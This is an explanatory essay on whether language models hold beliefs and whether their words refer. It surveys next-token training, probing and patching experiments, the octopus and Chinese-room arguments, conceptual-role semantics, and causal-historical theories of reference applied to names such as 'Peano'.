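# Do Language Models Have Beliefs, and Do Their Words Refer?

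## What a language model does, and what belief and reference are

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Engineers train it on books, websites, articles and code, often trillions of words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training as assistants. They produce fluent and often correct sentences about the world, and these sentences raise two questions in the philosophy of language and mind. When a model produces "Water boils at 100 degrees", does the word "water" refer to the stuff in rivers and kettles, or does it only tend to appear near certain other words? And does the model take the sentence to be true?

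Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and whether their words refer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about meaning and mind.

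### From text to probabilities

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or parts of rarer ones, all from a fixed list. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a typical tokenizer keeps the common words whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

When GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, is given the prompt "The capital of France is", its tokenizer cuts the prompt into five tokens. The network turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through twelve layers, each of which adds a value to every number. In each layer, an operation called attention lets information from the lists for earlier tokens flow into the lists for later ones, so the final list for "is" can also carry information about "capital" and "France". These intermediate numbers,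 called activations, change with the prompt, while the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same.

From the final activations at "is" the network computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text.

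GPT-2 does not rank "Paris" as the most probable next token. If the program always picks the most probable token, it writes "the capital of the French Republic" over and over. One run that chose tokens with some randomness gave "that of the great French historian and poet Maurice de Loewie". Larger and later models complete the prompt correctly. The probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, and a city's name is only one possible continuation, since many English sentences have "the" after "is".

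Training makes the distribution match real text. At each point in the training text, an algorithm computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT*, for example, GPT-2 gives "three" a probability of 39.71% after "One, two,". If the training text continued with "three", the loss there would be −ln(0.3971), or about 0.92; at a probability of 90%, it would be about 0.11. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

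This first stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers first train the model on sample prompts with good responses. Then people rank alternative responses, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training shifts the model's weights toward responses that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and score it in place of the second network, for instance +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

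### Reading and altering activations

A correct answer is weak evidence about how a model produced it, since the question and its answer may have been in the training data. Researchers therefore also study the model's activations, mostly in two ways.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect some feature from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent speaker continues with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To test whether a network tracks the subject's number, researchers collect its activations on many sentences labeled by whether their subjects are singular or plural, train the probe on some of these, and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also have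 learned to work out the answer itself.

To intervene on an activation is to change it while the network runs and see what happens to the output. In a 2022 study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about number made the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Another technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Van Duijn and colleagues use a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that places the Colosseum in Rome. The experimenter copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the probability of "Paris" recovers:

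effect = (P after patching − P in the Colosseum run) / (P in the Eiffel run − P in the Colosseum run)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 in the Eiffel run, 0 in the Colosseum run and 0.6 after patching. The effect is then 0.75, and that one activation carries most of what the model needs to produce "Paris". This doesn't settle whether the activation represents the Eiffel Tower's location, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong.

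### Reference and association

In text, the word "water" often occurs near "drink", "river" and "wet", follows "glass of", and can appear in many of the same places as "milk". Nobody disputes that a language model learns such associations in great detail. Reference, by contrast, is a relation between a word and a thing. "Water" refers to H2O, a substance that was in the oceans long before anyone had a word for it.

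In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone there knew chemistry, its people could have written exactly the same sentences as people on Earth, with the same associations, yet their word "water" would have referred to the other liquid. If Putnam is right, statistics over text do not fix reference by themselves, and something outside the text must help fix it. Accounts of meaning differ over what that is and whether meaning requires it.

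On the descriptive account, a word refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. For "water", that description might be "the clear drinkable liquid that falls as rain". A language model can produce many such descriptions, but they consist of more words, which must also refer to something. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

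According to the causal-historical account, which comes from Saul Kripke and Putnam, someone first applied a word to a thing, and later speakers picked the word up from earlier ones. The word still refers to that thing when someone uses it today, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about the thing or is wrong about it. The question for a language model is whether training on people's writing makes it part of this chain of use.

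According to the conceptual-role account, a word's meaning is its place in a web of inferences. Someone who grasps "water" can conclude from "there is water in the glass" that the glass is not empty and that its contents will freeze if they get cold enough. Text is full of evidence about such inferences. The account also works well for terms like "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful without any clear object to refer to. One well-known problem is that if meaning depends on the whole web, changing any part of it could change the meaning of every word. Another is that Ned Block's 1986 version requires roles that run from perception through to action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way.

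Much of the debate depends on which of these accounts one accepts. For example, a well-known argument about an octopus that taps an undersea cable is meant to show that text alone cannot teach meaning, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks that meaning is conceptual role.

### What it takes to believe something

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Most people believe that Paris is the capital of France, even while they are asleep or thinking about something else. Philosophers were debating what it is to have a belief long before language models existed.

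Representationalists hold that believing that Paris is the capital of France means having an internal state with that content, which plays the right role in inference and in guiding action. To decide whether a machine has this belief, they would want evidence about its internal states from probes and, above all, interventions. If altering a single state changed the model's answers about French ministries and embassies as well as its answer about the capital, that would be strong evidence of belief. Fluent answers alone would be indirect evidence at best.

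For dispositionalists, the belief that Paris is the capital of France just is a pattern of speaking, acting and reasoning as if it were. To test for the belief, we would check many behaviours, such as whether the model gives the same answer in French, corrects a user who writes "Lyon", and routes a visitor to the foreign ministry through a Paris station. This view allows for in-between cases, since a system may have only part of the pattern.

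Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires, taken together, best predict what the system does, assuming it is rational. A chatbot that answers "Lyon" may have the geography wrong, or it may have it right and be playing a confused tourist at the user's request. We can tell which only by looking at more of its behaviour. For interpretationists, the evidence that a system has beliefs is that attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its outputs better, or more simply, than the alternatives do.

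Some people reject the question of whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category mistake, and a milder view that it is a convenient fiction.

In 1981, Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges. Anyone who goes purely by conversational behaviour has to credit it with beliefs, while a representationalist can point to the lookup table and deny that it has any. Unlike this machine, actual language models have a limited capacity for memorization, and although they memorize some passages word for word, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training material. So we can't deny them beliefs on the grounds that they only recite.

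### Believing, saying and predicting the words

Let p be the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. Believing p, saying p, and assigning a high probability to words that express p are three different things. The first two are easy to confuse because an honest, well-informed speaker who says p also believes it. But an actor says things on stage that he does not believe, and everyone believes many things they never say. A model trained on enough English will assign a high probability to "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", but we would not conclude from this that it has a belief about how some cat died.

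The probability of the words also depends on the text before them. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that state that the capital of France is Beijing and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. The paper's expectation is that a well-trained model will do well without the false statement, do moderately to badly after the one false sentence, and almost never answer "Paris" after a coherent paragraph about Beijing as the heart of France. A person who reads that paragraph does not change her mind about France. She might still correctly guess that its next sentence ends in "Beijing," and a model may be doing the same.

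There is a difficulty of principle as well. The probability of a whole sentence is a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

P(w1, …, wk) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wk | w1, …, wk−1)

"Paris is the capital of France" and "The French capital is Paris" state the same fact, but the products of their token probabilities will differ. Adding "as everyone knows" lowers the product without changing how credible the fact is. A degree of belief, or credence, attaches to the proposition, and there is no agreed way to derive it from the probability of a sentence. Keeling and Street (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner summarize, call this the bridging problem and regard it as intractable.

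A model's answers also depend on how it is asked. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested models on the same facts using sentences to complete, questions, multiple-choice items and true/false statements. Facts that a model had acquired in multiple-choice form carried over to the other tasks, excluding true/false, only 3% to 42% of the time. This makes it harder to claim that the model believes those facts, at least if a belief should be available for any task.

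### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

Millière and Buckner argue that the objective used to train a language model does not completely describe what the model does. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to reproduce, but an account of the eye that mentioned only reproduction would leave out that eyes see. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict the next one. This inference also ignores post-training, which optimizes the model for other things. The argument that a model neither means nor believes anything because it merely predicts tokens depends on the same inference.

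Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why the dismissive description stops at token prediction, when one could equally say that the model only multiplies arrays of numbers. If the reason is that its makers optimized it for predicting tokens, then later optimization should count as well. They compare a model with post-training to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer reworked it for that use with colours and moulds. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction cannot explain how models differ. A model that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice both predict tokens, so that fact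 cannot explain why the first is good on the no-hitters of the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

The Play-Doh argument doesn't apply to a base model, because nobody has reworked it, but the argument from explanation does. Neither argument shows that a model's words have meaning or that it has beliefs, and Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of meaning. A pocket calculator, for example, has the function of answering sums but has no beliefs about numbers. The objective and the training data still matter because they limit what a network can learn, but one has to examine the trained network to find out what it does within those limits.

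The answers about meaning and belief may also differ. A railway timetable has meaning, and it can be wrong about when a train leaves, but it has no beliefs. A dog may believe that there is food in the cupboard without having words for food or cupboards. A model's sentences could therefore refer to things in the world, as the sentences in a book do, even if the model does not believe them. The two questions are still related, because on Kripke's version of the causal-historical account, a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she got it from, and an intention, like a belief, is a state of mind.

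## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that language models cannot learn what words mean is a thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020) introduced it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), when the leading models were BERT and GPT-2 and many researchers wrote that such models understood language. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a lot about grammar and about which words are similar, but they argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it gets.

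### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and type messages to each other using telegraphs and an underwater cable that earlier visitors left behind. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. He may also notice that some words, such as "coconut" and "mango", turn up in similar contexts.

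One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be friendly and coherent. Then A sends detailed instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how it worked for B. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build it even if he had the materials. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would have nothing useful to send, and if A survived, she would realize he wasn't B.

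In their view, O's message about the catapult makes sense only because A interprets it. She thinks it comes from B, assumes that B means something by it, and supplies the meaning herself. Users of a fluent chatbot may be doing the same.

Bender and Koller define their terms carefully. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by an utterance, for example to pass on some information or to get a window opened, and it is about something outside language. Meaning is a relation between the two:

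M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) such that speakers can use e to evoke i. Understanding e means working out i from it. A listener starts from e's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts, and adds guesses about the speaker and the situation. For instance, if a photographer asks a woman to "do a Napoleon", she has to work out that he wants her to put a hand inside her coat.

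The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. No system can keep up human-like conversation about new situations without meaning, so a sensitive enough test will expose a language model.

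Steps 1 to 3 are meant to establish step 4. Step 5 adds a prediction about behaviour, which one could reject while accepting the rest.

Bender and Koller support step 3 with a second, simpler case. In it, someone trains a model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, without showing it what any program outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller admit that the test is unfair, and their point is that it is unfair because the text of the programs does not include information on how to execute them.

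Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. It isn't clear why the learner would need this. A unit test is text like any other, and a model predicting the expected output will lower its loss by learning what the code does. Much English text is similar. For example, a recipe may be followed by comments on how the cake turned out. So step 2 can be true even though the text contains plenty of evidence about what the words are about, which is a reason to doubt step 3.

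### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The octopus argument has two well-known predecessors. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognizes the characters only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside are handing in stories and questions and reading what he hands out as answers. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

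A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains a second system that does understand it. Searle finds this absurd, because that system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether following such rules can ever add up to understanding.

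In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad described two versions of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Learning it as a second language would be very hard, but cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Learning it as a first language looks impossible, since each definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program was in this second position. He proposed grounding words in perception, so that basic words like "horse" would get their meaning from learned detectors that pick out horses from sensory input, and other words would be built up from those.

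Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them to learn the detectors. His worry carries over to language models because they learn only from words, not because of how they compute.

Searle grants that the room gives perfect answers but denies that they show understanding. In the octopus argument, Bender and Koller instead deny that a system with access only to form could keep giving good answers, which makes their argument easier to test and to refute.

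### Missing meaning or missing information?

O may fail the bear test because he doesn't know what words mean, or because A and B never wrote about fighting off large animals. Suppose the real B grew up on a remote island and had never heard of bears. She would know what "stick" means and still have no good advice. Suppose instead that the cable had carried a whole public library, including some wilderness guides. O might then save A's life by sending her a passage on lashing a sharp stone to a stick, without having any idea what a bear is. Understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for giving useful advice, so the bear test is weak evidence for step 3.

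Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as he likes. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, so to keep up without grasping meaning, O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O could instead use a procedure for producing replies, just as a pocket calculator uses a procedure for adding to handle far more sums than anyone could list. Language models also do more than look up stored replies. The argument about infinite memorization doesn't settle whether what they do counts as grasping meaning.

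The catapult example raises a different problem. If someone put a coconut, a mango and a rope in front of O, he could not tell which was the coconut. More text might help him describe a coconut as round, brown and hairy, but he would also need to know what those words pick out. He therefore lacks something other than text. Whether this means that "coconut" has no meaning at all for him depends on step 1.

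Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence that children need interaction with other people, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner could get from text, particularly since, as Millière and Buckner point out, language models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters.

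### When models give useful answers

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 in O's place. They gave it the start of a story in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist for help against a bear. In one continuation, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, the survivalist tells him to place the sticks over his head, and says his heart will then stop and he will feel no fear. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and got seven, six, ten, five and one continuation without a number. They suggested that this arithmetic problem was beyond any pure language model.

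That suggestion has not held up well. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, already cited work in which a language model solved complex quantitative problems. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have since matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Chatbots now routinely give sensible answers to practical questions they are unlikely to have seen in the same form. Step 5 is false if it predicts that ordinary users will soon expose a model by asking such questions.

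One reply suggested by Bender and Koller's paper is that current chatbots are not language models in their sense, since they use the term only for systems trained solely on string prediction. Chatbots have also gone through post-training, and many have learned from images. The paper allows that a system could learn meaning from such additional data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intents. Whether the human ratings used in post-training connect a model's words to the world is a separate dispute. The reply is fair, but it means that the argument no longer covers the systems most people talk to and that only a base model would be a clean test of it.

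Another possible reply is that good answers do not require meaning. By 2020, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller concede that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, but they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. One could say the same about giving advice on bears. However, if success at a task would not show that O has meaning, his failure does not show that he lacks it, and the thought experiment no longer supports the conclusion. The argument would then have to rest on its definitions or on an intuition like Searle's.

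They could also point to mistakes that models still make. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. A gap this large suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on which sentences are common, although people also overlook typos in predictable sentences. Newer models that write out their reasoning first do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. The experiment does not show that models use only such statistics, because a system that just guessed likely sentences would almost never decode an unlikely one.

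Agents, which are models that can run programs and see the results, raise a further problem for step 2. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the things communicative intents can be about. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has dealt with the thing "file" refers to. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but note that the feedback arrives mostly as text in the prompt and changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. That caveat seems less serious for "file" than for "coconut", since human programmers also learn about files largely by reading what appears on a screen.

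### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, reject step 1. They argue that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference without showing that it does. Besides "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", they give other examples of words and phrases whose meaning does not seem to come from a referent:

- Nobody has ever made an "aphid-sized accordion", but we understand the phrase.
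- There is no king of San Francisco, yet we can reason that if there were one, he would live in the Presidio, a district of the city.
- "Treaty" seems to refer to a document, but a treaty stays in force if someone burns the paper.

Piantadosi and Hill's most developed example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones. We would recognize all of these as stamps, even though we had never thought of them before. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" comes from its place in a small theory about paying, attaching things to letters and having the letters delivered. In another example, which they borrow from Block, most of us know very little about what force and mass ultimately are, but f = ma still means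 something to us because each term has a definite relation to the others.

If meaning is conceptual role, text could teach much of it. Piantadosi and Hill reason that people's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a 2021 study that found that the relations among colour words inside text-only models partly match the relations among colours in human perception. On their account, O has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks another part, such as what coconuts look like. They compare him to people who don't know that water is H2O, and so couldn't identify it by its chemical composition, but whose word "water" still means something.

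These examples work better against the octopus story than against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. The definition requires a communicative intent, and they allow that intent to be about a hypothetical world, so someone can intend to talk about a perpetual motion machine even though none exist. But if people can mean things by words for what nobody has perceived, O's inability to see coconuts isn't enough to show that he means nothing.

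That leaves the question of whether a model has communicative intents. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably do some implicit planning when they produce text. There is now some evidence for this from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Van Duijn and colleagues describe. The model's activations represented candidate rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the second line changed. So the model plans ahead, at least over a short distance. But an intent to communicate also involves wanting to have some effect on a listener, and planning a rhyme does not require that.

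### Problems for the conceptual-role reply

One problem is holism, the view that each word's meaning depends on the whole web. A person who learns that she can buy stamps with a credit card now means something slightly different by "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill accept this and say that the meaning of "stamp" shifts along with the meaning of "payment". But then two people with different beliefs about the postal service never mean quite the same thing by "stamp", and a model's words change meaning with every training step. This makes it hard to explain how two speakers can disagree about stamps rather than just mean different things by the word.

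A natural response is to require similar roles rather than identical ones. Researchers can measure some kinds of similarity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study that matched words across languages well enough to translate between them, using only the structure of the words' representations. This leaves open how similar two roles must be for the words to share a meaning.

Millière and Buckner think the most critical problem is a different one, that it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns are inferential roles at all. "Pepper" is probable after "salt and", but nobody infers that there is pepper from the fact that there is salt. Inference is also normative. Someone who accepts that there is water in the glass ought to accept that the glass is not empty. But a base model is trained to predict what people write, so if most writers commit some fallacy, the model lowers its loss by committing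 it too.

Experiments suggest that models only partly capture the inferential roles of words. Berglund and colleagues report that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to conclude that B is A. A model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Models make this inference easily when the relevant facts are in the prompt, but they don't reliably make it from what they learned in training. In other experiments, models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then made mistakes in applying it that no person who could give the definition would make.

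How damaging this is depends on what we think a conceptual role is. If it is just a pattern of causes and effects among internal states, then both models and people have incomplete roles for many words. But if inferring means taking on commitments that others can hold you to, better scores on such tests would not be enough. We would also need to know what makes a model answerable for its conclusions.

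The last problem is how to get from relations among words to truth. "The lighthouse is north of the harbour" is true only if "north" picks out a particular direction. But the relations among direction words stay the same if we turn the whole compass by 90 degrees, since north is still opposite south and next to east. In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written out as text. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when they had rotated the world, but not when they had scrambled which word went with which direction. So GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, but it needed some examples to establish which way they pointed in that world.

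Piantadosi and Hill think that someone with the right relations can work out what a word refers to. This is plausible for "stamp" if "letter" and "pay" already refer to something, but those words need referents too, which is the same problem as with Harnad's dictionary. According to Millière and Buckner, Block himself questioned whether conceptual role is the content of a thought or only helps to determine it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that inferentialism, the view that rules of inference give words their meaning, also needs to tie meanings to some interaction with the world.

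Piantadosi and Hill can accept that reference requires something more, because they treat it as one optional part of a word's role. The text itself might supply what is missing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that people's dealings with things have left traces in the relations among their words, and that training turns these traces into numerical relations inside a model. The causal-historical account explains more directly how text could be enough. If a word's history of use links it to a thing, a model may be able to refer to coconuts without having seen one, just as a history student can refer to Napoleon without having met him.

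## Whether a model's use of a name inherits its reference

Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician known for his axioms for arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has read only one sentence about Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts this claim to a friend at a picnic, where ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells out the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything. If a language model learns from the same sentence and then writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, is its word "Peano" more like Luke's or the ants'?

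This question is about semantic reference, which is what a word picks out on a given occasion, rather than speaker's reference, which is whoever or whatever the speaker has in mind. The name "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano even if the model has nobody in mind.

### Speakers who know little or are wrong

According to the descriptive account, Luke's "Peano" refers to whoever fits the description he associates with the name. His only substantial description is "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that person is Gödel. On this account, then, his message would be about Gödel, and true. But it is about Peano, and false. This is Kripke's argument from error. Kripke's argument from ignorance is about people who know too little to single anyone out. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, and can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann,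 can still refer to Feynman by using his name.

Luke may have a correct description of Peano, "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'", but he could refer to Peano without it. Suppose both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel" and later generations gave them the names we use. Luke would still be talking about Peano, though the description would no longer fit him. The description "whoever my community calls 'Peano'" would still fit, but only because of how other people use the name. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, notes that some philosophers still defend improved versions of the descriptive account.

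On Kripke's causal-historical account, Luke refers to Peano because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that began with Peano's parents. At each link, the person who learns the name must intend to keep its reference the same. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to her pet aardvark, she lacks this intention, so her "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark. Much of the debate about language models is about this condition.

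Putnam makes a similar point about substances with Twin Earth, a planet that has a different clear liquid, XYZ, instead of water. We can truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth, and its inhabitants can truly say, in their language, that there is no "water" here. Beliefs about the liquids can't explain this difference in what the word refers to, since they were the same on both planets before chemistry. The word "water" also didn't change its meaning when chemists worked out water's composition, because they discovered what water was rather than redefining the word. The difference seems to be that one community developed its word around H2O and the other around XYZ.

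Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is partly that ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees the word applies to.

### What the training text passes on

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument that a model's words cannot refer because its inputs are only strings of symbols. People wrote those strings and used "Peano" in them to talk about Peano. Luke doesn't know the history of the name and wrongly believes that it leads back to the man who proved incompleteness. If that history can still fix what his word refers to, a model's lack of access to the history does not show that its words fail to refer.

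Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano depends entirely on whether it connects to him by the right kind of chain. They say they have no decisive considerations either way. Their evidence for such a connection is that chatbots use language in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them look more like members of our speech community than ants do. This is fairly weak evidence, because a good imitation of a speaker would look the same.

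They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, Luke's sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he can refer to Peano, which suggests that a speaker doesn't need to perceive the world to refer to things in it. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we can't infer from his case whether a system without wants or intentions could do the same.

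Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demanding view that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. They take more seriously the view that she must intend, perhaps only implicitly, to use the word as her community does. Ants have no such intention, but small children seem to, even though they can't explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

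### Why history alone is not enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's natural history does not in general ground its reference. He calls the view that it does "naive externalism". Ostertag thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's optimism about models rests on this view, though they do not explicitly endorse it.

His argument starts from the claim that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between the two cases. Suppose John develops paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, while José and Maryan do not. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis rather than José or Maryan, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop it.

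Our word "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ because H2O was present when people used the word and XYZ was not. But this history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Oxygen is part of H2O, so it was present on all the same occasions, and any causal chain that leads from our word to H2O also leads to oxygen. It doesn't help to add that someone once pointed at a sample and named it.

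Deference to chemists doesn't clearly help either. Chemists also say "water" when they want a glass of drinking water, and a sample that counts as water in one experiment may not count in another because it has the wrong mix of isotopes. So ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses of the word, and Ostertag doubts that a naive externalist can explain how they do.

One could reject Ostertag's account of explanation, but he replies that "because the word traces back to H2O" is still a poor explanation once we notice that the word also traces back to oxygen.

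The same problem arises for "Peano", because the people at the christening were in causal contact with the baby's nose as well as with the baby. Presumably the name refers to the whole boy because his parents meant to name the whole boy. This suggests a limited reply to Ostertag. The history of a name includes the intentions of the people who introduced it, and those intentions may have settled what the name refers to long before anyone trained a model. The oxygen argument shows that a purely causal history is not enough for reference, but it does not show that every later user needs an intention as well. Ostertag relies on Kripke's condition for that further claim.

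He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds.

### Objections from internalism

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism itself. As internalists, they explain meaning by what happens in the minds of language users. On their view, a word works like an instruction that activates concepts in someone's mind. People understand each other because their internal languages overlap enough, and people, not words, refer. A reader gets exactly the same data from Luke's message and the ants' trail. The message seems different only because the reader assumes that Luke meant something by it.

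An externalist can agree that a reader might be unable to tell a model's use of a name from a person's. A perfectly forged banknote looks the same to a shopkeeper as a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from.

Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and suppose that it becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it is fairly obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. But externalists can explain what is odd about the ant-trail model. Its "Peano" has no connection to Peano, unlike the Wikipedia model's, even if the two models produce identical sentences.

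The objection about externalism's scope is harder to answer. The causal-historical account best suits names and natural kind terms like "water". "Democracy" and "love" have histories too, but it isn't clear what object those histories lead back to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and it isn't clear where a model is. So even if a model's "Peano" refers, many of its other words may not. Koch argues that the account also covers terms for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", since people can introduce a word for any reasonably objective type using examples, but this argument doesn't cover "here".

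Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a model's claims true or false, since otherwise nobody could say which parts of a machine-written biography of Peano are wrong. They suggest that the biography can be about Peano without referring to him, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. A reader can then check the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" against the facts, so for fact-checking it may not matter much whether the model's use of his name refers to him.

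### The argument that outputs are meaningless

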